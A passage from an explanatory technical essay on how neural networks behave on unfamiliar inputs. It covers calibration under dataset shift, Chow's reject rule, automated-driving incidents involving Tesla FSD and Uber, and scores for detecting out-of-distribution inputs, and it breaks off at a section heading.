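With two classes, temperature scaling also doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence. The ostrich still ranks above every real pigeon, so no cut-off can reject the ostrich while accepting the pigeons. Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique that works only on a ReLU network's output can identify these inputs as unfamiliar.

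### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues therefore changed the training. In their simpler method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), half of each training batch consists of noise images. They made these by shuffling the pixels of training images or choosing pixels at random, then blurring the images and restoring the contrast. The real images keep the usual penalty. On the noise images, the penalty increases with the network's highest confidence, so it is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability.

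A second method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), searches for the small change to each noise image that raises confidence the most, then trains the network on the altered image. The table shows the average confidence of three versions of the CIFAR-10 network. Confidence can't be lower than 0.10, since there are ten classes.

| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
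| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

The methods barely reduced accuracy, and training on noise even lowered confidence on house numbers. It had no effect on confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10 but show different things. Such photographs are probably closer than noise to the inputs a deployed system would receive.

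The theorem also applies to networks trained with ACET, because they are still ReLU networks. Hein and colleagues could still reach 99.9% confidence by scaling up noise, although for the CIFAR-10 network they now had to scale it by a median factor of 45.3. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the median factor was 9.9 with both ordinary training and ACET.

### An extra class that wins far from the data

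An obvious remedy is to add a "none of these" class and train it on unrelated images. But if the new class has an ordinary score, the theorem applies to it as well. Some class will win with near-certainty far from the data, and it need not be the new one. Rashid and colleagues solve this by giving the extra class a score that grows faster than the others. Their method, PreLoad, uses

$$z_{\text{extra}} = \sum_i w_i\, G_i(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_i > 0$$

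where $G_i(x)$ is the activity of unit $i$ in the last hidden layer. The ordinary scores are weighted sums of the same activities without the squares. As the activities grow, the squares eventually dominate, and Rashid and colleagues prove that the extra class's probability approaches 1 for almost every direction in a ReLU network.

The extra class may overtake the others only on very extreme inputs. Suppose one hidden unit has activity $t$, the leading class has the score $2t$, and the extra class has the score $0.1t^2 - 3$. At $t = 10$ the scores are 20 and 7, so the network still assigns almost all the probability to the leading class. The extra class overtakes it only beyond about $t = 21$. To protect against less extreme inputs, Rashid and colleagues also trained the extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous images.

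To compare the method with others, they set each one's cut-off so that it accepted 95% of familiar images, then measured how many unfamiliar inputs it also accepted. The table gives the results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The last column averages the results over six collections of other images, two of them noise.

| Method | Noise scaled up 10,000 times | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 51.1% |
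| Training for equal probabilities on unrelated images | 100% | 11.7% |
| Ordinary "none" class | 20% | 5.7% |
| Statistical model of the hidden activity | 0% | 38.0% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6.0% |

Training for equal probabilities on unrelated images worked fairly well on other images but failed completely on scaled-up noise. The statistical model had the opposite weakness, so a method that works far from the data may not work close to it. PreLoad did well at both, partly because it uses the squared score for distant inputs and the training images for nearby ones. The ordinary "none" class accepted a respectable average of 20% of the scaled-up noise, but the error bars are consistent with one of the five training runs accepting all of it and the other four accepting none, so a developer who trained the network once could easily have missed the fault.

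### Networks that fall back on a constant guess

Kang and colleagues found that confidence usually falls as inputs become less familiar, although the ReLU theorem might suggest that it normally rises. They trained image and text networks on eight datasets, using three training penalties, and tested them on data that differed from the training set, such as blurred photographs, sketches and product reviews by new customers. They measured unfamiliarity by how easily they could train a second, simple classifier to tell the new data from the training data.

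As inputs became less familiar, predictions moved towards what Kang and colleagues call the optimal constant solution, the single output that would give the lowest average training penalty if the network couldn't see its input. For a classifier, this output gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. For a network that predicts a number and a margin of error, it is the average of the training values with a wide margin. The predicted margins did widen on less familiar inputs, so the networks were not simply shrinking all their outputs.

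Kang and colleagues traced this behaviour to the layers' weights. In the networks they examined, each layer's weights responded mainly to the limited set of activity patterns that training inputs tend to produce. Unfamiliar inputs matched these patterns less well, so their signal shrank as it passed through the later layers. The output then came mostly from the fixed offsets, which on their own produced something close to the optimal constant. The same trends appeared with batch normalisation, layer normalisation and no normalisation.

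This is consistent with the ReLU theorem because the two results concern different changes to the input. Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis limits the size of the inputs and considers new directions, while the theorem keeps the direction fixed and increases the size. Both effects can occur in one network. For example, the gap might be 4 for a familiar photograph and 0.5 for an unfamiliar one, which lowers the confidence from 98% to 62%. If the network has no offsets, multiplying the unfamiliar photograph's pixel values by 20 then raises the confidence to 99.995%.

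The evidence also shows only a tendency to move toward the constant. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network averaged 80% confidence on house numbers, whereas a complete return to the constant would have given 10%. Kang and colleagues tested only the product reviews that the model had misclassified, to increase the difference from the training data. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this choice probably exaggerated the effect.

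The researchers also report exceptions. When they altered images of digits to fool a network, its predictions moved further from the constant and the signal inside it grew stronger. Another network estimated people's ages from photographs. Its predictions moved toward the constant, as expected, when the faces were blurred, but it predicted higher ages when the researchers added speckled noise instead. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noisy photographs were unfamiliar images with a lot of a familiar feature, much as the ostrich had a lot of weight.

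### When the constant guess is safe

A classifier that falls back on the class frequencies in its training data when an input is unfamiliar can still have high confidence if one class is much more common than the rest. If 95% of the training scans are healthy, it will label an unfamiliar scan "healthy" with 95% confidence, and the scan will look routine. With ten equally common classes, its confidence would be only 10%, which any sensible cut-off would catch. The 95% confidence would be accurate only if 95% of the unfamiliar scans were also healthy, and a clinic that sends unusual scans may well have more sick patients.

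Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the training objective so that the constant guess is itself cautious. They trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns on average

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

The best constant action is therefore to abstain. On four image datasets, these networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while ordinary classifiers almost never abstained. They earned about as much reward as ordinary classifiers on familiar images and more on unfamiliar ones. Kang and colleagues don't claim that this is the best way to abstain.

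When one class dominates, the better default depends heavily on the rewards. With 95% healthy scans and the same rewards, always answering "healthy" earns 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 on average, which is more than abstaining earns. A network that fell back on this guess would label every unfamiliar scan healthy. Abstaining would be the better default only if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded 19.

### Calibration under gradual shift

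Even if confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs, it may fall more slowly than accuracy. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked well on familiar data but often failed under even moderate shift (recounted in Lehmann, Gawlikowski et al., *Beyond Accuracy*, 2026). For some time, this led researchers to expect calibration to get worse as the data moved away from the training set.

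*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image classifiers with three newer ones on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, and on 97 altered or newly collected versions of it. The older networks became more overconfident as the images got worse. The newer ones, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ordinary photographs, and their calibration improved under distribution shift. On a newly collected test set, expected calibration error fell by 0.022–0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016–0.051 for the older ones.

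Confidence rose relative to accuracy in both groups. The newer networks had started out underconfident, and this shift cancelled some of that underconfidence, so their improvement did not mean that they recognised unfamiliar images. Suppose a network is right 85% of the time on clear images with an average confidence of 75%. If fog reduces its accuracy to 65% and its confidence to 66%, it looks almost perfectly calibrated.

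This also explains how temperature scaling can do harm. If a developer used clear images to raise the network's confidence by ten points, its confidence would match its accuracy on those images but exceed its accuracy by 11 points in fog. Hekler and colleagues observed this pattern in EVA, where temperature scaling raised calibration error by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest levels of corruption, compared with leaving the scores alone.

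The newer networks did not keep their advantage on medical images. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and then degraded the images, calibration error rose along with the number of mistakes. They conclude that the earlier robustness came from training on huge numbers of similar images rather than from the networks' design.

Artificial blur and noise may also be a poor guide to the changes that occur in practice. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as new mammography scanners and different stains on tissue slides. Networks that started from large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, whichever correction they applied. Temperature scaling also worked better under shift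 when the data used to choose the temperature included a small number of unrelated images, such as photographs of textures for chest X-ray models.

The improvement often came with worse calibration on familiar data. The texture photographs presumably raised the temperature, and because a single temperature applies to every input, this lowered confidence even where it had been about right. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that the added images often did harm when they averaged several networks, although averaging generally improved calibration.

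Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 pretrained networks on satellite and aerial images, eight of them built specifically for such images. They kept each network fixed and trained a small classifier on its output. All 16 got worse as the researchers added increasing amounts of artificial cloud and noise. At the highest level of cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the classifiers remained so confident that a rule for rejecting low-confidence answers would have rejected almost none. Temperature scaling and averaging several classifiers did not prevent this. Replacing the small classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

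The networks built for satellite images were no better calibrated on clear scenes than those trained on everyday photographs, and they became more overconfident under every kind of corruption. On the two datasets where all the networks received the same colour images, the satellite networks' calibration error under moderate cloud was 0.44, compared with 0.25 for the general networks. Lehmann and colleagues found that cloud changed the satellite networks' internal activity less, although these networks lost just as much of the information that the task needed. This may explain their overconfidence. If their activity stayed close to that of a clear scene after cloud had hidden the ground, the small classifier's input would have contained little indication that anything was missing. This is nearly the reverse of the shrinking signal that Kang and colleagues describe, and is closer to pattern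 completion.

Few developers would have noticed this. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers introducing models of this kind, and none reported how well calibrated the model was.

### What a confident error requires

The third step of the argument against relying on graceful degradation was that networks treat unfamiliar inputs like familiar ones, often with high confidence. Distributed representation does not by itself cause this. In the code of overlapping circles that Hinton and colleagues describe, a dot far off the sheet of paper falls inside none of the circles, so every unit stays off. A classifier reading those units would give the guess it makes when no unit is active. ReLU units can also form a distributed code, but each responds more strongly the further an input moves to its positive side. Both codes spread every item over many units, so their different behavior off the sheet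 comes from how single units respond.

A confident error also requires a fixed list of answers and an input that activates features favouring one answer over the rest. An input can do this because it is very large, because it has speckles that resemble wrinkles, or because it shows a cloudy field that the network represents much like a clear one. Finally, training must not have discouraged confidence on such inputs. Ordinary training doesn't discourage it, because every training example has a right answer on the list.

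These conditions are common enough to make the third step a serious risk, but whether that step holds for a particular network depends on the kind of unfamiliar input. After training on noise, Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had the lowest possible confidence on noise but 76% confidence on photographs of objects it had no class for. A developer who tested it only on noise would have missed the high confidence on photographs.

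## When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

A confident error does harm only if someone acts on it, and the harm depends on what they do. The fourth step of the argument against relying on graceful degradation was that, when stakes are high, an unmarked error can do more harm than no answer. Testing that step requires an exact definition of "high stakes", which engineers have had since the 1950s.

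### Chow's rule

Worn type and smudged ink left some characters too damaged for the first text-reading machines to read reliably. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, treated this as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer assigns a loss in advance to each outcome, including rejecting a character, and looks for the system with the lowest expected loss.

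Let a correct answer cost nothing, a wrong answer cost $L$ and an abstention cost $d$. If the chance that the best available answer is wrong is $e$, then answering costs $eL$ on average, while abstaining always costs $d$. The system should therefore answer only if

$$eL < d, \quad \text{that is,} \quad e < \frac{d}{L}$$

With $L = 50$ and $d = 1$, the limit is 2%, so the system should answer only when its best answer has at least a 98% chance of being right. For software that names the people in holiday photographs, a wrong name might be no worse than a missing one. The limit would then be 100%, and the software should always guess.

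Stakes in this sense depend on the ratio of the two costs, so a large $L$ doesn't make abstaining worthwhile if $d$ is almost as large. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* sets the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of rejection between 0 and 0.5. With two classes, the more probable one has at least a 50% chance of being right, so abstaining is never worthwhile if it costs more than half as much as an error.

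The rule's benefit also depends on how a model's errors are spread over its inputs. For example, a model might read 1,000 scans, with a 1% chance of error on each of 700 scans, 5% on each of 200 and 30% on each of the other 100. The table compares four policies for these scans, again with $L = 50$ and $d = 1$.

| Policy | Scans answered | Expected errors | Average cost per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
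| Answer everything | 1,000 | 47 | 2.35 |
| Answer if the chance of error is below 10% | 900 | 17 | 0.95 |
| Answer if it is below 2% | 700 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Refer everything | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Letting the model answer everything costs more than twice as much as not having it, even though it is right 95.3% of the time. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is worth using.

Chow also considered designers who can't put a price on an error. They can fix the share of inputs they are willing to reject and minimise the error rate for that share. His later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejections alone. If $R(s)$ is the share of inputs that the system rejects when the limit is $s$, the share it answers wrongly at a limit of $t$ is

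$$E(t) = -\int_0^t s \, dR(s)$$

Raising the limit slightly above $s$ admits inputs whose chance of error is about $s$, so errors grow by $s$ times the share admitted. In the example, raising the limit from 2% to 10% admits a fifth of the scans, each with a 5% chance of error, which adds one percentage point of errors. A hospital could therefore estimate its error rate by counting rejections, without checking which answers were right, but the estimate relies on the same probabilities as the rule itself.

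In practice, some errors are usually worse than others. Suppose the penalty is 50 for missing a disease, 2 for a false alarm and 1 for a referral. Answering "healthy" has the lowest expected penalty if the chance of disease is below 2%, and answering "diseased" has the lowest if it is above 50%. Patients in between should go to a doctor. A single confidence cut-off of 98% for both answers would refer many patients for whom answering "diseased" has a lower expected penalty.

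### When the probability is wrong

Now suppose that a model reports 99% confidence on inputs from a new hospital but is right only 80% of the time. At 99% confidence, the expected loss from answering is $0.01 \times 50 = 0.5$, which is less than the loss of 1 from referring the case, so the model answers. The true expected loss is $0.2 \times 50 = 10$. Chow's rule worked as intended, and would have referred all of these cases if the model had reported 80% confidence.

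*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on satellite and other remote-sensing images. For example, if a model is overconfident only when it answers "normal", the designer can raise the threshold for that answer without changing the others. This helps if the model makes the same kind of mistake after deployment as before. If it is overconfident only on foggy images, no confidence threshold can separate a foggy image at 99% from a clear one at 99%.

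At the noise level that Hao and Floresca examined for eye photographs, 16.8% of all MedGemma's replies were both wrong and confident. If an error costs 50 times as much as a referral, a clinic that accepted only the confident answers would have incurred a cost of $0.168 \times 50 = 8.4$ referrals per patient from those errors alone, compared with 1 for referring every patient. Even if an error cost only six times as much as a referral, the clinic would have done about as well to ignore the model. MedGemma had answered these cases correctly on clean images, so the 16.8% describes the damage done by noise, not the model's general performance.

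Whether a model should be trained to abstain also depends on how often it receives invalid inputs. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, training one model to refuse invalid images cut its mirages on blank images by 73.5 percentage points but added 12.2 points of false abstentions on valid ones. If a mirage is 50 times as harmful as a false abstention, and blank images are the only invalid ones, the training reduces total harm when more than about one image in 300 is blank. If uploads fail only once in 10,000 times, the training causes far more harm than it prevents.

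### Stopping, slowing down and carrying on

Chow's rule treats abstention as one action with one penalty, but engineers distinguish several ways a system can respond when part of it fails. A fail-stop processor halts before it can pass on a wrong result, and the other processors can tell that it has halted. A system with reduced function keeps running with less speed, accuracy or range, as a car does when its engine computer limits power after a sensor fault. A fail-operational system must keep working through the fault, usually by relying on a duplicate of the failed part. Aircraft flight controls are the standard example, since a plane can't stop in mid-air.

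Fail-stop behaviour is possible only if the system detects the fault. Detection is easy when two processors do the same calculation, because a difference between their results reveals a fault. A neural network that fills in a missing part of its input produces no such disagreement, so it can keep running with reduced function while appearing to work normally. Graceful degradation is much safer when the system also reports that it has degraded.

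For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but can't cope with the situation. A camera facing a low sun falls under ISO 21448, because every part of it may be working properly.

A third standard, SAE J3016, sets out who has to handle the fallback, which is the response when an automated system can't continue. In a partially automated car, the human driver watches the road and takes over. In a more highly automated car, the system itself has to bring the car to a state of minimal risk, for example by pulling over. Both driving systems described below relied on a person for the fallback.

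### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is, despite its name, a driver assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. In mid-2021, Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. This software is a way for FSD to abstain, but US investigators suspect that it doesn't work properly.

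The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), it upgraded the case in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a later stage that can lead to a recall. By then investigators had identified nine crashes, one fatal, and the inquiry covered about 3.2 million vehicles. In July, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by August 12. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published in October, describes the inquiry as under way.

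NHTSA's investigators based their factual findings on crash data and Tesla's responses. In the crashes they reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. In further crashes identified from Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a software update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which implies that it would probably not have changed the other six. NHTSA also believed that some crashes may have gone unreported because of gaps in Tesla's data.

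The claim that all this amounts to a safety defect is still an allegation, the word used in the July letter. NHTSA says only that the drivers "may have been unaware" that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities. A count of crashes can't show how often FSD handled glare or dust well, or how often human drivers crash in the same conditions.

Glare and dust are common, so these inputs were more incomplete than unfamiliar. The crashes are consistent with a network that filled in the hidden part of the road with the empty road it usually sees, but also with one that received too little signal to detect a vehicle. The public documents don't describe what happened inside the network, though they are much clearer about the missing warning.

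Some of the questions in the July letter concern false alarms. Investigators asked Tesla to describe every change it had made to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether any of those changes had caused the system to miss more real problems. They also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have had good reasons, since a driver who hears a chime for every patch of glare may learn to ignore it, but a silent yellow message is also easy to miss.

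### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle controlled by Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The road was dry and lit by street lamps, so poor visibility does not explain the crash.

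Uber's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path, according to the NTSB findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds and can stop on a dry road in roughly a quarter of that distance.

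The software lost much of this time because it was uncertain what Herzberg was and, according to *Blind Spot*, an account published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reset its tracking each time it reclassified her. As a result, it didn't recognise that she was moving into the car's path. About 1.5 seconds before impact, it classified her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her, but then it reclassified her as a moving bicycle and abandoned the plan.

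Uber's developers had disabled the automated system's emergency steering and braking because it was known to behave erratically. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was also off while Uber's system was in control. The operator was the remaining fallback, and the system alerted her about 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres away.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. She had been watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019). Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one, and the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But Uber could replay that crash, so its claim is little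 evidence of how the software would handle a different one.

The system had the evidence it needed, so this was not a case of gap-filling. It did not need to identify Herzberg to brake for an object moving into its path. The main technical faults were in the software around the classifier, which discarded a useful track whenever the label changed and had almost no way to act on a late warning. Better calibration would not have fixed either fault. Unfamiliarity may have contributed, since a person pushing a bicycle across a road away from a crosswalk is a less common sight than a cyclist or a pedestrian on a crosswalk.

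### When stopping is the worst choice

The strongest objection to the fourth step is that giving no answer can do as much harm as giving a wrong one. A self-driving car that stops in the fast lane whenever its camera data is ambiguous may cause the crash that stopping was meant to prevent. A doctor treating a poisoned patient who has stopped breathing may be better off with a guess at the poison that has a 60% chance of being right than with no guess, especially if the antidote is harmless.

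Chow's rule supports this objection. If a wrong answer costs 50 and abstaining costs 40, answering is better whenever the chance of error is below 80%. The guess about the poison has a 40% chance of error, so its expected cost is $0.4 \times 50 = 20$, half the cost of abstaining. The emergency can be high-stakes in the everyday sense but low-stakes in Chow's, because it raises the cost of abstaining along with the cost of an error.

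Besides stopping or carrying on, a car can usually slow down, increase its distance from the vehicle ahead or pull over at the next exit. The same calculation can compare all of these options. The costs below are invented, and $p$ is the chance that there is an obstacle the cameras can't see.

| Action | Expected cost | Cheapest when $p$ is |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at full speed | $1000p$ | below 0.1% |
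| Slow down | $1 + 100p$ | between 0.1% and 21% |
| Emergency stop | $20 + 10p$ | above 21% |

Slowing down is the best choice over most of the uncertain range, even though it delays the car and doesn't prevent every collision. A system that could only continue or stop would continue until $p$ reached about 2%, which is 20 times the risk at which slowing down becomes the better choice.

A partial answer can do the same for a classifier. Dymond's drone could report "flooded" without guessing what kind of land lay underneath, and Uber's car could have acted on the fact that something was moving into its lane without identifying what it was. In both cases, the system leaves out the detail it can't support but still gives the part someone can use, which a full abstention would needlessly discard.

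The objection therefore shows that the fourth step holds only in dangerous settings where some fallback is less harmful than the expected error. The X-ray that never arrived clearly meets that condition, because the fallback is to upload it again. A car in heavy traffic meets it only if its designers have given it a better fallback than stopping.

### Handing over to a person

In the earlier example, a referral cost 1. This assumed that the person who received the case would always get it right. If asking costs $c$ and the person is wrong with probability $h$, then the real cost of abstaining is

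$$d = c + hL$$

and the system should answer if

$$e < \frac{c}{L} + h$$

With $c = 1$, $L = 50$ and a doctor who is wrong 5% of the time, a referral has an expected loss of 3.5, and the error rate above which the model should refer a case rises from 2% to 7%. A model that is right 80% of the time should still refer its cases, since answering has an expected loss of 10. But each referral now reduces the expected loss by 6.5, compared with 9 if the doctor were never wrong.

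For a driver, $h$ depends mainly on how much time is left. Nobody could have taken over the car in Tempe with 0.2 seconds to go and avoided the crash, so the operator's chance of failing was close to 100% and handing over was as harmful as an error. Abstaining that late is in practice the same as not abstaining, even if the system logs it as an abstention. With five seconds and an attentive operator, the chance of failure would have been far lower.

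Xu, Ruan and Huang (2020), in *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that an unnecessary handover can also be dangerous. They count a network as undecided if the gap between its highest probability and the others is too small, and describe inputs that leave a network undecided although a person would find them easy. A driver who can see that the road is clear has no reason to expect a handover and may have stopped concentrating, so she may not be ready when the network hands over control. Xu and colleagues did not test this argument on drivers.

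Reliable automation makes this worse, because a driver who has seldom had to intervene tends to watch less closely. Researchers call this automation complacency, a term Digital Trends uses in its report on a crash in Fairfield, California. On October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway and seriously injured two police officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and nothing so far shows that poor visibility was involved. If the driver's account is true, he could not have seen a visual warning.

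What a company tells its customers can also affect how closely they watch. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla whether a series of public statements accurately described the system. One was a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this has little reason to take over when the sun is low. The agency had not established that any of the nine drivers had read such a statement.

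A visible abstention can help a person who lacks the time to check everything. Suppose a doctor receives 1,000 automated reports, 20 of them wrong, and can examine only 100 closely. If all the reports show the same confidence, she has to choose at random and will find two errors on average. If the system marks 100 reports as doubtful and those include 15 of the errors, she can find all 15. The other five become harder to catch, because unmarked reports now look safer.

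This calculation assumes that the doctor reads the marked reports properly and isn't swayed by the model's guess. We can't learn from the crash investigations how often people do this, because the investigations cover only drives that ended in a collision, not those in which a warning came in time and nothing happened. They are good evidence that late warnings fail, but much weaker evidence about how well early ones work.

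### When nearly every case needs review

*Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé, 2026) describes a system for insurance schemes in which farmers photograph their crops. If the system classifies damaged maize as healthy, the farmer gets no payout and may have no other protection. A false alarm does much less harm because it only causes an unnecessary review.

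The system has two stages. A small network estimates from a photograph the chance that the crop is damaged, and sends the photograph to a second network if the chance is above a threshold. The second network, which the researchers call the expert, distinguishes drought from weeds. During training, they kept only versions of the first network that caught at least 95% of damaged crops. They tested the system on 3,571 photographs from Kenyan farms, first clean and then degraded in two ways.

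| Images given to the first network | Sent to the expert | Damaged crops caught | Healthy crops cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.6% | 96.9% | 45.5% |
| Blur and changes in colour | 91.2% | 98.7% | 29.5% |
| Sensor noise | 96.8% | 99.7% | 11.0% |

Hagbe and colleagues describe this as failing towards consultation instead of confident error. The system caught more damaged crops as its images got worse, but it also sent on almost everything. With sensor noise, it cleared only about one healthy crop in nine.

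It is less clear that the first network's response to the noise reflected uncertainty. About 73% of the crops were damaged, so a network that shifted towards predicting the more common class would have produced the same pattern. Hagbe and colleagues also tested a single network with no second stage to refer photographs to, and it shifted the same way. With sensor noise, the share of damaged crops it caught rose from 91.2% to 97.3%, and the share of healthy crops it cleared fell from 72.2% to 31.6%. This resembles the drift towards a constant guess that Kang and colleagues found, although the crop study did not test that explanation. In a region where most crops were healthy, the same drift might cause the first network to send fewer photographs for review as the images got worse, which would be dangerous.

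The second stage's steady performance also doesn't show that it can handle noise. The researchers gave noisy images only to the first network, so the expert in the second stage received the same clean images, and got the same scores, in all three conditions. The researchers justify this by assuming that the expert's images pass through a controlled process on a server, and acknowledge that the protection weakens if that process fails. But if the noise comes from the farmer's phone, processing on a server may not remove it.

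We can use Chow's rule to check whether the first stage is worth having if a person reviews every case it sends on. For 1,000 clean photographs, it saves 144 reviews but misses about 23 damaged crops. This is worthwhile only if a missed crop costs less than about six times as much as a review. Otherwise, reviewing every photograph is cheaper. At $L = 50$, noise even lowers the system's total cost, because missing fewer damaged crops saves far more than the extra reviews cost.

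That conclusion assumes that reviewers are always available. Suppose 1,000 photographs arrive each day and a team can review 900. The team can keep up while the images are clean, but with sensor noise, 968 need review and the backlog grows by 68 a day. Reviewers who hurry to clear it will make more mistakes, which raises $h$ and so the cost of every referral. Degraded inputs also tend to arrive together, since one faulty batch of phones or one week of dust can affect hundreds of farms. A team that can handle the average referral rate may therefore still fall behind on its worst days.

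A reviewer is also of limited use if she receives only the same degraded photograph. She may know enough about maize to read it better than the network can, but she can't see what the camera didn't record. The system may save effort by requesting another photograph from the farmer before it refers the case to an agronomist.

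## Detecting that an input is unfamiliar

A detector is a program that gives each input a score, which is higher when the system's answer is less trustworthy. Developers set a threshold above which the system declines to answer and instead requests another photograph or refers the case. Chow's rule requires an accurate probability of error, but a detector only has to rank inputs with untrustworthy answers above the rest.

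### Three targets

A detector can be designed to flag inputs that are unusual, inputs whose true class is not among the model's possible answers, or inputs that the model will get wrong. People often confuse these targets. For an app trained on ordinary photographs of 50 mushroom species that labels each new mushroom "edible" or "poisonous", the table gives an input that meets each target without meeting the other two.

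| Mushroom | App's answer | Target it meets |
|---|---|---|
| A listed edible species lit by a blue torch | "Edible" | The input is unusual |
| A poisonous species missing from the training set, almost identical to a listed poisonous one | "Poisonous" | The true class is not on the list |
| A clear photograph of a listed edible species that resembles a poisonous one | "Poisonous" | The answer is wrong |

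If the app had to name the species, it would always be wrong about an unlisted one, so detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting wrong answers overlap for most classifiers. They still differ, because a classifier also makes mistakes on species it was trained on.

Someone deciding whether to eat the mushroom cares whether the answer is right, so for them, refusing to judge the torchlit photograph is a false abstention. Dietterich's lecture slides, *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2021), list four threats to a classifier: an input's features may be ambiguous, the labels of similar examples may be unreliable, there may be few similar examples, or the class may have been absent from training. A detector that looks only for unfamiliar inputs can miss the first two problems, because they can also affect familiar inputs.

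### Four scores

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the classifier's highest softmax probability and treating a low value as a warning:

$$s(x) = \max_k p_k$$

The maximum softmax probability requires no extra computation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it remains competitive with much newer scores.

Because the softmax ignores the overall size of the logits, its raw input scores, two inputs with completely different logits can have the same confidence, as Salehi and colleagues point out. Liu and colleagues' energy score, from 2020, also takes account of how large the logits are:

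$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$. Strong evidence for any class lowers the energy, so high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. High energy also suggested an unfamiliar input in Hopfield's memory, but there the energy was computed from pairs of units rather than from the outputs.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the activity of the last hidden layer, usually called the features. A developer records the features $h(x)$ of the training examples and averages them within each class to get $\mu_c$. The developer also calculates a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average:

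$$D(x) = \min_c\, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes a deviation count for more in a direction where the training examples hardly vary.

Developers can also train several networks on the same data, each from a different random starting point, and measure how much they disagree. If $p_m$ is the prediction of network $m$, $\bar{p}$ the average over all $M$ networks and $H$ the entropy, or uncertainty in bits, then

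$$\text{disagreement} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Suppose two networks both give "cat" and "dog" a probability of 50%. The average prediction has 1 bit of uncertainty and so does each network's own, so the disagreement (the difference between them) is zero. If one network gives "cat" 99% and the other gives "dog" 99%, the average still has 1 bit of uncertainty, but each network's own prediction has only 0.08, so the disagreement is 0.92. Since the average prediction is the same in both cases, only the disagreement shows whether both networks treat the picture as ambiguous or have learned different rules for it.

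### An example where the scores disagree

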